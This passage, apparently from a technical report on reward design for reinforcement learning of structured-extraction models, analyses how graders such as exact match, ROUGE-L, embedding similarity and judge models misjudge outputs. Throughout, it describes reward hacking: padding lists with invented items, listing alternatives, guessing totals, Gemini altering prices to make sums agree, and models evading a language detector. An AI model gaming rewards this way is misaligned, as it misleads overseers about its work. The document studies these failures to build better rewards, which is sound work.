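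A larger penalty would make the model more cautious. With 0.3 for a correct blank and a penalty of h for an invented value, the break-even point in the last column is (0.3 + h)/(1.3 + h). The penalty h would have to be 3.7 to require 80% confidence before the model writes a purchase order number.

Their reward also does not penalize a wrong value in a field that has a gold value. Nearly every invoice has a total, so a model that cannot read the total can write a plausible amount without lowering its reward. With a penalty of 0.5 for such errors, guessing would raise the expected reward only when the model's confidence is above one-third. This penalty seems worth adding for amounts and account numbers, since a wrong total can do as much damage as an invented purchase order number.

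### Listing alternatives and padding lists

A model that is unsure between two values can write both. If the gold value is "30 days", a containment check gives full credit to "30 days or 60 days", while an equality check gives it 0. Under token F1, the answer has five words and shares two with the two-word gold value, so it scores 2 × 2/(2 + 5) = 0.57. Choosing one of two equally likely values would score 1 if right and 0.5 if wrong, for an average of 0.75. Token F1 therefore encourages the model to choose, although writing both still scores higher than choosing the wrong value.

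Lists are easier to exploit. Let T be the total similarity of the matched pairs in Extract-0's list formula and N the number of extracted items plus the number of gold items, so that the score is F = 2T/N. Suppose the model adds an item whose similarity to a still unmatched gold item is s. If s is above the matching threshold of 0.35, the new score is at least 2(T + s)/(N + 1), and

$$\frac{2(T+s)}{N+1} > \frac{2T}{N} \iff sN > T \iff s > \frac{F}{2}$$

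An extra item therefore raises the score whenever its similarity s exceeds both 0.35 and half the current score F. Because F can't exceed 1, a similarity above 0.5 is always enough.

The earlier example, with two extracted items against three gold ones, scored 0.36. If the model adds an invented item with a similarity of 0.5 to the unmatched gold item, the score rises to 2 × (0.9 + 0.5)/6 = 0.47. The invented item could be a tool the customer never bought, or a repeat of an item already extracted, as long as its description resembles the unmatched gold item's.

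Part of the incentive to pad comes from F1, so it remains even when items are scored by an equality test. If every similarity is 0 or 1, an extra item with probability c of being right raises the expected score when c exceeds F/2, where F is the current F1 score. At a score of 0.36, any chance above 18% is enough. Under cosine similarity, even an item that is certainly wrong can raise the score. Wang and colleagues' condition that amounts agree to within 0.05 removes most of this additional incentive, since an invented item would need the right price to earn credit.

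### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test for whether optimising one reward can make things worse under another. A policy π is a way of behaving, here a model with particular weights, and V₁(π) and V₂(π) are its expected scores under the two rewards. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

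$$V_1(\pi) < V_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad V_2(\pi) > V_2(\pi')$$

Two rewards form a hackable pair if they rank any two policies in opposite orders. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and raising one score can never lower the other.

If the true reward for the Northgate invoice is the share of fields with correct content, Output A scores 1.0 and Output B scores 0.6. The mixed reward of ROUGE-L and relative difference gave A 0.83 and B 0.92. A model that always writes B therefore beats one that always writes A under the mixed reward but loses under the true reward, so this pair of rewards is hackable.

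Per-field equality and the true reward are also a hackable pair, even though equality gave outputs A and B the same score of 0.6. A model that writes A 99% of the time and a record with every field wrong the other 1% has an expected score of 0.594 under equality and 0.99 under the true reward. A model that always writes B gets 0.6 under both, so the second model scores higher under equality but lower under the true reward.

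The paper's main theorem relies on the same kind of mixing. If the set includes all stochastic policies, which choose their actions at random as language models do, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. For any finite set of policies with at least two that behave differently, a reward always has a less trivial unhackable partner. The proofs assume a finite environment, and no real model can realise every possible policy, but the result makes it unlikely that any practical extraction reward is unhackable in this sense.

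Field weights, like comparison rules, can make an extraction reward hackable, even if every value is judged perfectly. In one of the paper's examples, a robot cleans rooms worth 1, 1.5 and 3, and the reward is 1 for each room. The robot gets a higher reward for cleaning the first two rooms than for cleaning only the third, although the first two are worth only 2.5 together. An extraction reward with equal field weights has the same flaw if a correct total is worth more than a correct supplier and date combined.

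Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. Training may never reach the policies that the rewards rank differently. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, a reference policy and the one that is optimal for a learned reward. For extraction, this suggests that a developer can hand-score a sample of the model's records from before and after training to check whether the true score fell while the reward rose.

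### Learning from a faulty grader

How much a faulty grader harms training depends on how often it accepts right and wrong answers. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and random errors. If p is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, they find that it changes over time as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

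Here η is the learning rate, σ(p) is the standard deviation of the reward, and J is again the average reward for right answers minus the average for wrong ones. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of training. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear, and errors only slow this down. If J is zero, the model drifts. If J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate.

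If the gold record is correct, equality can't produce a negative J, because a wrong value never equals the right one, but a similarity reward with a cut-off can. Suppose a model usually rewords late-fee clauses when it reads them correctly, but mostly copies the usual wording with a different number when it gets them wrong. A ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.7 might then accept 30% of the right clauses and 60% of the wrong ones. J would be −0.3, and the model would get worse. Equality might accept only 20% of the right clauses and none of the wrong ones, so J would be 0.2 and the model would improve slowly. These rates are invented, but Outputs A and B follow the same pattern.

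The theory also suggests that false rejections and false acceptances affect late training differently. With some false rejections, the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, rather than the 1/t² expected with none. In Gupta and Joshi's own code-generation runs, however, false acceptances did more harm. At a J of 0.3, the models scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections, 14.6 when most were false acceptances, and 20.8 with a clean grader. The 1/t result applies to a late stage of training that a short run may never reach.

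Other results fit the theory less well. Gupta and Joshi report that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when a grader flipped 30% of rewards, although J was still 0.4. They also point out that with a penalty for drifting from the reference model, training settles at a level that depends on J, so longer training may not make up for the errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied test suites for code that accept some wrong programs but have a positive J. As the theory predicts, these wrongly accepted programs did not become more common in any of three model families. But their share clearly fell in only one family and stayed flat in the other two, even when training continued to twice the length.

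The theory's larger gap is that it assumes errors are random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested systematic errors by training two small models on sums of decimal numbers, where every answer could be checked. When a grader rejected correct answers in a common format, training was slower but ended at a similar level. Even a grader that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, because one model switched to Chinese and the other padded its answers with repeated words that kept the language detector from identifying them as English.

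Systematic false acceptances caused a lasting loss of accuracy. One grader accepted any answer within a fixed percentage of the truth, much as a numeric similarity reward gives credit for a total that is nearly right. By about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer the models gave. Nearly every output got full marks, so the groups gave the models little to learn from, and accuracy levelled off below what a clean grader achieved. A grader that accepted errors on only one side of the truth produced worse results, especially for the larger model, even though it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. The researchers suggest that it pushed the models towards over- or underestimates. Extract-0's preference for the lower of two readings is a milder bias of the same kind.

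Extract-0's number rule should do less harm than the tolerance in this experiment, because a total that is 1% off still scores slightly less than an exact one. If the outputs in a group differ only in the total, GRPO's normalisation turns that small gap into a clear signal. But in a five-field record, the 1% error lowers the overall score by only 0.002, and small differences in the wording of other fields can easily outweigh that.

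Egashira and colleagues also built graders that accepted any answer containing a particular word. Accuracy levelled off when the word was "Certainly" and fell to nearly zero when it was "python". They attribute the difference to how well outputs containing the word would score under a correct grader. The models that said "Certainly" still did the sums, while those that wrote Python made up the program's output. By this reasoning, credit for near-miss totals should mostly stall progress in extraction, while credit for invented line items could make records worse. Using a correct grader on every tenth step largely repaired the stalled runs, but the collapsing runs needed it on every second step. Occasional scoring by a more expensive judge might help extraction in the same way.

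### Can exact match be gamed?

Gupta and Joshi report that *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), a paper on rewarding individual reasoning steps, calls exact match "unhackable". This is false under the formal definition of Skalse and colleagues, as the mixture of Output A and an occasional useless record shows. It is nearly true in a narrower sense, because if the gold record is correct and the test is plain equality, no wrong value can get credit and the model cannot exploit the comparison itself.

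Most real tests are not plain equality, and they have loopholes besides accepting a blank when the gold total is 0. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of mathematical answer checkers that found one configuration accepting answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. A model could round the totals on large invoices to the nearest unit and still get full credit from such a checker. Equality also rewards a model for matching annotators' errors in the gold data, and the model can learn to repeat those errors if they are regular enough.

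Even a flawless equality test checks only the value, not how the model arrived at it. If 70% of the training invoices set a 30-day deadline, a model that always writes "30 days" averages 0.7 on that field without reading the invoice. Reading the clause gets a higher reward only once the model can do it with more than 70% accuracy. A model that always writes "30 days" would be wrong on every invoice with a different deadline, but a test set with the same mix of deadlines would still show 70% accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparable case in logic puzzles, where models listed the labels that the checker compared instead of working out the rule behind them.

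A reward that checks whether fields agree with each other is even weaker. Checking that line items add up to the total requires no gold record, but a model can pass by changing a price. Wang and colleagues saw Gemini-3-Pro alter prices and invent tax items to make the sums agree, even without training on such a reward. Comparing each price with its gold value would catch this.

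## How often each grader misjudges an extraction

To measure a grader's errors, researchers can collect a model's outputs, ask people which are correct, and count the disagreements. This requires no training, but the results come in two forms that are easy to confuse. The false-rejection rate ρ⁻ is the share of correct values that the grader rejects. Many studies instead report q, the share of rejected values that are in fact correct. If a is the share of the model's values that are correct, and the grader never accepts a wrong one, then

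$$\rho^{-} = \frac{q\,(1-a)}{a\,(1-q)}$$

Suppose a grader rejects every wrong value, and half of the values it rejects are correct. Its false-rejection rate, the share of correct values it rejects, is then 11% for a model that gets 90% of its values right and 67% for one that gets 60% right.

### Correct values that exact match rejects

In *Revisiting Relation Extraction in the era of Large Language Models*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2023) used GPT-3 to find related pairs in a text, such as a drug and its side effect. Crowd workers then re-graded the pairs that exact match had marked wrong. They accepted 52% of these pairs on medical case reports and 50% on news articles. On a third dataset, they accepted 37% of the rejected pairs from a smaller model fine-tuned for the task.

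Lu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Exact Match*, found even higher shares for event extraction (finding the events in a text and their participants). They sampled 800 items and left out any that exact match had accepted. Exact match agreed with human annotators on only 31% of the participants that models had extracted. Since it had rejected all of them, the annotators must have accepted the other 69%. The corresponding share for the words that signal an event was 71%.

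Exact match rejects far fewer correct values once a model has learned the annotators' habits. When Lu and colleagues replaced exact match with a judge model, GPT-4o's F1 score on participants rose from 16 to 78, while that of PAIE, a small fine-tuned model, rose from 68 to 88. As a rough estimate from these ratios, exact match missed about 80% of what GPT-4o got right but only 23% of what PAIE got right. GPT-4o was also the judge and may have favoured its own answers, though probably not enough to explain the gap. Putting eight worked examples in the prompt did not raise GPT-4o's exact-match score. The lower rejection rate for a fine-tuned model is another reason to run supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward.

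The length of the extraction also matters. When the grader changed, the six general-purpose models that Lu and colleagues tested gained at least 52 points on participants, which average 2.5 words, and at least 31 points on event words, which average 1.2. Exact match should therefore misjudge an invoice date or total much less often than a late-fee clause, especially if the reward parses dates and numbers before comparing them.

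*Inside-Out* (2025) shows that exact match can reject most correct answers even when nearly all its rejections are right. It grades short factual answers that a model gives from memory. For P26, the Wikidata relation that links a person to a spouse, exact match accepted 669 answers. A judge model accepted another 2,887, and human checks suggested that 95.5% of those were right. Exact match therefore rejected 80% of about 3,426 correct answers. Yet fewer than 1% of the answers it rejected were correct, because the model also produced more than 300,000 wrong ones. If the dataset lists each distinct answer only once, exact match would reject a smaller share of correct answers in training, where the standard wording comes up many times.

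Rule-based checkers in mathematics have the same problem. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that a popular checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct, counting an answer as correct only if two language models both accepted it. They checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake. The checker most often rejected correct answers because of ordinary words in the answer, formatting, or notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. They had generated about a million answers, so the checker probably rejected around 10% of the correct ones. They also trained a small judge to recheck rejected answers, and report that adding it to the reward raised pass rates by up to 10% on problems with hard-to-check answers.

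### Different wording and faulty gold records

These figures include both cases where the model words a value differently from the gold record and cases where the gold record is incomplete or wrong. A similarity reward can only help with differences in wording.

Lu and colleagues had experts sort the cases that exact match misjudged. The two largest groups were answers with a few unimportant words added or missing, and correct answers that the annotators had left out of the gold record. Lu's group says the share of omissions was similar to the 38.7% that Han and colleagues found in 2024. If that holds, even a perfect comparison of extracted and gold values could recover only about 60% of the misjudged answers. In an example from Wadhwa and colleagues, a news article places both Waco and Crawford in Texas, but the gold record lists only Waco, so exact match counts Crawford as an error. Such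 omissions are probably rarer in an invoice schema, where annotators must fill in every field, but they can still occur in lists of line items.

*Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* has a simpler case, an Afghan province with two spellings. The unusual spelling, "paktya", appears in only about 4% of the gold items, and an alias table handles it. But an alias table can't fix the other faults in the gold province column, which include regions such as "southern afghanistan" and cells with several values. The post therefore adds a second check against a list of the country's 34 provinces. The list comes from an outside source because one compiled from the gold column would include its errors. This check only confirms that a province exists, so the reward still needs the comparison with the gold value.

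Some gold values are false. *GenRES* (2024) found a benchmark that lists the company Barrick Gold as a person who lived in Toronto. A model that reads the text correctly loses credit here under any comparison with the gold value, even one that judges perfectly whether the two mean the same thing. Such errors may be common in older benchmarks. Crowd workers in Wadhwa and colleagues' study also re-graded the gold relations that the models had supposedly missed, and judged that between 23% and 37% of these were not real omissions.

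The judge Lu and colleagues use sees the source text as well as the gold record, so it can accept a correct answer that the annotators missed. But the reward then depends on how well the judge reads the document, which is the skill training is meant to teach.

### Numbers, negations and embeddings

Similarity rewards reject fewer correct extractions than exact match does, but those based on embeddings also accept many wrong ones. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested the answer grader in LlamaIndex, a library for building applications on language models. The grader accepts an answer if its cosine similarity with the reference is at least 0.8. Across nine encoder configurations, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers. J, the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones, was between 0.025 and 0.175. In theory, a model could still learn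 very slowly if errors at that level were random, but these errors are systematic.

Frias also audited a system that uses cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning. The system approved all 56 edits that changed the meaning, with cosines from 0.832 to 0.9997, and all 15 faithful rewrites, with cosines from 0.869 to 0.993. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" gave a cosine of 0.96. When the edit changed a quantity, the ranking was nearly inverted. In two sets of texts, the altered instruction scored lower than a faithful rewrite in only 16% and 7% of comparisons, so no choice of cut-off would fix the problem.

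Word overlap explains most of this. People can reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they usually change most of the words when they paraphrase it. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal overlap, the two strongest encoders ranked the paraphrase higher in 79% to 90% of comparisons, though the encoder in the audited system was at chance overall. An extraction model that rewords freely, as in Output A, produces cases like those in the first test. After supervised fine-tuning, correct and incorrect clauses may both copy most of the gold wording, and a strong encoder might then distinguish them. This evidence is thin because each cell of the matched test had only ten pairs, one annotator labelled them, and a language model generated the texts in a single style.

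Studies of negation show similar results. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compares a headline about polar bear DNA and obesity with a paraphrase and with its negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) makes a similar comparison using a long sentence about grant funding, where the paraphrase and the negation each differ from the original by only a word or two.

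| Test sentence | Encoder | Cosine, same meaning | Cosine, negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Polar bear | bge-large-en-v1.5 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Polar bear | e5-large-v2 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Polar bear | multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Grant funding | SONAR | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Single sentences can mislead, and the encoders did better in Cao's larger test. When people had rated two sentences as nearly equivalent, the encoders scored the true paraphrase above the negation 77% of the time on average. For pairs that people had rated only roughly similar, this fell to about 48%.

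Encoders have even more trouble with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 encoders on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, here 20% and 5%. The encoders placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. MiniLM, the encoder in Extract-0's reward, did no better than chance, scoring 50.6% on the 1,000 original questions. With four-digit whole numbers, the size of many invoice totals, the average was exactly 50%. The best result was 74%, by an encoder much larger than MiniLM, on numbers such as 0.8. This test is harder than the comparison a reward requires, because the encoder has to represent "over 15%" as a condition and not just distinguish two numbers.

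Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested closeness more directly. They gave 24 encoders phrases such as "2 meters", "2.5 meters" and "7 meters", and checked whether the nearer quantity also had the higher cosine similarity. The nearer quantity scored higher in 68% of comparisons on average, and in 70% for MiniLM. Many errors seem to come from spelling. For example, the two encoders that the paper examines most closely both place 2.5 closer to 7.5 than to 3. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding did no better than the 0.6-billion version. Reweighting the vectors' dimensions raised the average by less than two percentage points.

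This problem is easy to fix for numeric fields, because a reward can parse the numbers and compare them, as Extract-0's reward does. It remains for numbers inside free text, like the 30 days in the late-fee clause.

Harmless edits can also lower cosine similarity considerably. *Prototype Transformer* (2026) reports average MiniLM cosines of 0.96 for sentence pairs that differ in British and American spelling, 0.89 for abbreviations, 0.83 for synonyms and 0.78 for typos. A cut-off of 0.9 would therefore reject many sentences that differ only in an abbreviation. The low score for typos may be useful in extraction, where a misspelt supplier name is an error.

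Fewer tests cover dates and names. Deng and colleagues left dates out because comparing them is more complex, and none of these encoder tests swaps one party for another. To test judge models, *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) replaces a person, place or date in a document with another of the same type from elsewhere in that document. The same method would work here. On an invoice, it would put the due date in place of the invoice date, or the customer in place of the supplier, which are mistakes an extraction model might make.

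### Judge models and human annotators

The best direct evidence on judges comes from the same 800 items from Lu and colleagues. The table shows how often each grader agreed with the annotators on whether an extracted value was correct. Exact match rejected every item, so the agreement rate for accepting everything is 100% minus the exact-match rate.

| Grader | Event words | Participants |
|---|---|---|
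| Human annotators | 89% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 80% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 76% |
| Accepting everything | 71% | 69% |
| Embedding similarity, cut-off 0.5 | 51% | 64% |
| Exact match | 29% | 31% |

In both columns, embedding similarity did worse than accepting every extraction. Two of the five judges also did worse than that on event words. GPT-4o was clearly better, but it disagreed with the annotators on 15% of participants, compared with 6% among the annotators.

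A reward like Wang and colleagues' also uses its judge only when the equality check fails, so these are the relevant items. They are the hardest, so the error rate over all values would be lower. If equality settled 70% of values and the judge got 15% of the rest wrong, the combined error rate would be 4.5%.

Agreement alone doesn't show which way a judge errs, but the table limits how high each error rate can be. If all of GPT-4o's errors on participants were false rejections, it would have rejected 22% of the correct values and J would be 0.78. If they were all false acceptances, it would have accepted 49% of the wrong values and J would be 0.51. The second case would be much worse for training.

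A grader's accuracy also depends on the question it is asked. Lu and colleagues also asked each grader whether a gold item appeared among the model's extractions. For event words, Gemini agreed with the annotators only 51% of the time, while a grader that rejected every item would have agreed 72% of the time. Embedding similarity reached 85% on this question, close to GPT-4o's 87%, probably because the gold items were correct and mostly single words. Embedding similarity may be adequate for short labels.

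Giving GPT-4o written criteria for borderline cases raised its agreement on participants from 81% to 85%, and these criteria can be adapted to each dataset's annotation rules. All five judges are from 2024 or early 2025. Current models are probably better, but a developer would need to check this on the fields being extracted.

In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning Planning*, Ding, Ke and colleagues (2024) combine a judge with a word-overlap test and give credit only if a value passes both. They use this reward to train a small model that chooses the order in which a language model extracts the parts of a relation or event. Adding the overlap test to the judge can only reduce false acceptances and can only increase false rejections. But the false acceptances it removes are the less worrying ones. The overlap measure divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in both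 texts, which gives 0.50 for Output A's correct late-fee clause and 0.71 for Output B's wrong one. A threshold of 0.6 would reject A's clause before it reached the judge, but B's would pass, so only the judge could catch the error of 60 days.

### From fixed outputs to training

A false-acceptance rate is an average over the wrong answers that a model happens to give. If w_k is the share of its wrong answers that belong to kind k, and α_k is the rate at which the grader accepts that kind, then

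$$\rho^{+} = \sum_k w_k\,\alpha_k$$

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of wrong clauses that copy the gold wording with one number changed, and 1% of all other wrong clauses. If these near copies make up 5% of the model's wrong clauses, ρ⁺ is about 5%, and the judge looks reliable. If training raises their share to 60%, ρ⁺ rises to 54%, although the judge hasn't changed. Training does push a model's errors toward those the grader accepts, as it did with the tolerance grader of Egashira and colleagues.

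False rejections also depend on the sample. In the first test by Xu and colleagues, about 9% of all answers were correct but rejected by the checker. During training on 5,000 difficult problems, the figure was about 20%. They had chosen problems on which models rarely passed the checker, which probably explains part of the increase. Early in training, the checker rejected every answer in the group for half of the problems, while the language models that labelled the data rejected every answer for only 35%. The groups that make up the difference could have taught the model something but gave it no signal.

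A developer can repeat the human check on outputs from later in training. The most useful values to label are those that fail exact match but are accepted by the judge, because they include every wrong value the judge accepts, provided the gold record is correct.

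## Training experiments on extraction and function calls

Labelling a model's outputs can measure how often a grader is wrong, but finding out what the model learns from the grader's mistakes requires a training run. The cleanest experiment would train copies of one model on the same data with different rewards, then test them all with a measure that favours none of the rewards. Four published experiments on outputs with fields come fairly close to this. None reports repeating a run with a different random seed, so a small difference between two rewards may be due to chance.

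### All-or-nothing rewards and partial credit

Ni and colleagues make the most direct comparison, on function calls. Their model, Qwen3-0.6B, first learned to imitate the token probabilities of a larger, 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, a process called distillation. They then trained copies of it with GRPO, using 8 outputs per prompt and varying the reward between copies. The training data combine four collections with about 128,000 examples in total.

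The binary reward gives credit only for a fully correct answer, and the similarity reward is STAR's ROUGE-L rule, which doesn't use embeddings. Another arm uses a reward from *ToolRL* (2025), a paper on training models to use tools, and another uses a reward based on SWiRL, a method that scores individual steps. The independent measures are two public benchmarks with their own scoring, BFCLv3 and ACEBench.

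| Reward after distillation | BFCLv3 | ACEBench |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 49.56 | 39.00 |
| Binary | 51.05 | 35.70 |
| ToolRL | 48.59 | 40.50 |
| SWiRL | 51.10 | 40.30 |
| Similarity (ROUGE-L) | 51.70 | 53.00 |

The similarity reward beats the binary one by 0.65 points on BFCLv3 and by 17.3 on ACEBench. In a separate test, Ni and colleagues kept the similarity reward and varied two settings of the distillation stage, which helps show how much of these gaps could be noise. Across seven combinations, the final BFCLv3 score ranged from 50.62 to 51.83. The binary reward's 51.05 falls inside that range, so the BFCLv3 result is effectively a tie. On ACEBench the seven scores ranged from 47.80 to 53.00, and even the lowest is 12 points above the binary reward. The published setting has the highest ACEBench score of the seven, so the 17.3-point gap is probably a little inflated.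 Using the average of the seven scores, 49.8, the gap would be about 14 points.

Output format may explain why the gap is so much larger on ACEBench. The training data write function calls in JSON, and Ni and colleagues used a prompt for BFCLv3 that asks for the same format. ACEBench has its own prompt and expects calls in Python syntax. Plain supervised fine-tuning on the JSON data lowered the original model's ACEBench score from 27.20 to 2.10, which they attribute to overfitting to the format. They say the binary reward generalises badly because it punishes answers that work but differ in form from the reference.

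This is plausible but incomplete, because the similarity reward also requires the JSON format. Another possible reason is that their training discards groups in which the outputs are all completely wrong or all perfect. If the binary arm used the same filter, it would have dropped every prompt on which none of the 8 outputs matched exactly. The model would then have trained mostly on prompts it could already handle, whereas training with the similarity reward could still use many of the harder ones.

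The tie on BFCLv3 is more relevant to most extraction projects, because an extraction model, such as one for invoices, normally works with the prompt and output format it was trained on. The ACEBench result matters more to a developer who wants one model to handle formats it has never seen.

The experiment also cannot show whether ROUGE-L helped. Unlike the binary reward, the similarity reward scores each argument separately, gives credit for inexact strings, and scores plain-text replies by word overlap. An arm that scored each argument by exact match, with everything else unchanged, would separate these effects. The ToolRL arm is a rough substitute, since its reward also gives partial credit for matching function names, argument names and argument values. Its ACEBench score of 40.50 suggests that partial credit alone doesn't explain the whole gain, but its reward differs from the similarity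 reward in other ways too.

The fact-checking experiment by Yuan and colleagues shows that partial credit can help even when the reward does not compare wording. Their model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, writes a JSON verdict that contains matched passages from the claim and the source, a chain of reasoning steps, a label, a confidence and a diagnosis of the error. They applied supervised fine-tuning on 4,992 examples, then ran GRPO with either a binary reward for the label or a detailed reward for the separate parts. On 1,590 test claims, the detailed reward raised the label's F1 score from 64.9 to 69.0. For the binary reward, they report only "<65". The share of outputs that were valid JSON rose from 72% to 100% with the detailed reward and stayed at about 72% with the binary one.

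Most of the detailed reward depends on the form of the output. A matched pair of passages gets full credit if both passages are present and of reasonable length and the model marks the pair with a permitted status word, whether or not the passages actually correspond. The correct label contributes 0.15 to a total that can reach 1.28, plus a bonus of up to 0.15 for confidence. The paper reports that the quality of the matched passages rose from 0.917 to 0.997, but it measures quality with the same form-based score that the model was trained to raise, so the increase is weak evidence that the matches are correct.

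Much of the practical gain seems to come from valid syntax. Before reinforcement learning, 28% of outputs failed to parse and about 35% of the rest had the wrong label, so roughly 47% parsed and had the right label. Afterwards, every output parsed and 69.6% had the right label. A binary reward with a small bonus for valid JSON might have achieved a good part of this gain, but the comparison did not include one.

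The failure of the binary reward is also hard to explain. Yuan and colleagues write that 5 to 7 of the 8 outputs in a typical group scored 0. But in a group with two successes, standard GRPO still gives a strong signal, with an advantage of +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. Chance may have contributed, since a model that guesses between two labels will often earn the full reward with bad reasoning. Whatever the cause, this experiment is weaker evidence against all-or-nothing rewards than it appears.

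The detailed reward also made the model label claims unsupported too often, and its F1 score on one of three other benchmarks, HaluEval, fell from 42.0 to 39.4 (on the other two it rose by 8.6 and 10.6 points). Yuan and colleagues attribute this bias to the diagnosis field, where the model can earn credit for both an error type and a suggested fix when a claim is unsupported. An extraction reward could create a similar bias if some values had more sub-fields to fill in than others.

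### Adding word overlap to exact-match F1

Two other experiments start with an F1 score over extracted items, a reward that already gives partial credit. Both add word overlap and other terms to it, so they come closer to testing whether credit for near misses helps.

In *EAGER*, Adjali, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained GoLLIE-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on seven event-extraction datasets at once. For each event in a text, the model writes a small Python object with named fields. An attack, for instance, has fields for the attacker, target, instrument and place, and for the word in the text that signals the event. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with 4 outputs per text.

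The basic reward has one term for output that parses and another for the average F1 across six measures of whether the model found and classified the events and their participants. The other rewards add four more terms to it, either one at a time or all together. The test score is an average of the same six measures on unseen texts, so any bias in it would favour the basic reward.

| Reward | What the added term checks | Average F1 |
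|---|---|---|
| Basic | | 27.36 |
| Basic + groundedness | Whether each value appears word for word in the text | 28.73 |
| Basic + over-generation | Whether there are more events and participants than in the gold record | 28.78 |
| Basic + coverage | Whether there are fewer events and participants than in the gold record | 28.45 |
| Basic + span precision | Word overlap with the closest gold value, with a penalty for extra words | 28.99 |
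| All of these | | 30.79 |

The word-overlap term gave the largest single gain, 1.63 points. The coverage term, which counts events and participants without comparing the values with the gold ones, gave 1.09. Rewarding near misses may therefore add only about half a point, a difference that a second training run could easily reverse. The four separate gains add up to 5.5 points, but all four terms together gained 3.4, so the terms are probably partly redundant.

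Nearly all of the full set's gain comes from two datasets. The score rose by 6.7 points on PHEE, which covers drug effects, and by 15.9 on M2E2, a news dataset. The average on the other five datasets was 21.8 with all the terms and 21.5 with the basic reward, and the full set did worse on two of them. M2E2 has 6,013 texts but only 1,105 events, so at least four-fifths of its texts contain none. Inventing events is therefore especially damaging to the score there, and the over-generation term alone raised the M2E2 score from 30.2 to 39.2.

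The additional terms also changed the kind of mistakes the model made. Compared with the basic reward, every version produced at least 2,086 fewer superfluous participants across the test sets, but at least 430 more missing ones. The groundedness term increased missing participants the most, by 2,422, while the full set of terms increased them by 956. The groundedness term averages over the values the model extracts, so the model can raise this score by leaving out any value it is unsure of copying correctly. On an invoice, the same change would mean fewer invented purchase order numbers but more blanks where a number exists.

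Adjali and colleagues normalise each reward term separately within a group of outputs, then add the terms together. This prevents a term with a wide range of scores from dominating the sum. However, a term on which the outputs hardly differ then counts as much as one on which they differ widely. If three outputs have a coverage of 1.00 and a fourth has 0.98, that small difference affects the total as much as a large difference in F1. With six terms, F1 supplies only about a sixth of the signal, and an extraction reward built this way could put too little weight on whether the values are right.

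Li, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond path selection*, did a similar experiment on scientific papers. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to extract tasks, methods and datasets, and the relations between them, such as which method a paper applies to which task. They trained on 1,000 examples from SciER, a collection of 106 annotated papers. In one arm, the reward was F1 alone. In the other, they added rewards for word overlap with the gold entities, for citing evidence that appears in the text, and for following certain patterns of reasoning, which they detected by searching for expressions such as "leads to".

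| Test | F1 reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| SciER, entities | 76.18 | 77.55 |
| SciER, relations | 48.84 | 54.59 |
| Unfamiliar topics, entities | 68.93 | 70.05 |
| Unfamiliar topics, relations | 42.34 | 45.72 |

All figures are exact-match F1 scores. The SciER test set has 1,626 relations, so the 5.75-point gain is unlikely to reflect only the choice of test examples. The gain probably doesn't come from the overlap term, which rewards correct entity boundaries, because entity scores rose by only 1.4 points. The evidence and reasoning terms bear more directly on relations. The prompt for the combined reward also includes instructions to cite the supporting phrase and explain the relation, which might help by itself if the F1 arm had a simpler prompt. Li and colleagues did not test the terms one at a time, so the table can't show what caused the gain.

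### Changes that mattered more than the reward

Adjali and colleagues found the largest effect when they changed the prompts. Each training prompt describes the type of event to be found, together with ten types that do not occur in the text. In normal training, all outputs in a group come from the same prompt and are often so alike that they earn the same reward. Schema-Contrastive Advantage Estimation (SCAE) instead uses a different random selection of ten absent types for each output. Within one group, the model might have to distinguish an attack from an arrest and a trial for the first output, and from an election and a purchase for the second. This makes the outputs differ more, so fewer groups have equal rewards.

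| | Basic reward | Full reward |
|---|---|---|
| Without SCAE | 23.56 | 22.54 |
| With SCAE | 27.36 | 30.79 |

The four additional reward terms lowered the average by 1.0 point without SCAE and raised it by 3.4 points with SCAE. Adjali and colleagues conclude that better reward design is not enough if the outputs in a group are too similar for the reward to distinguish.

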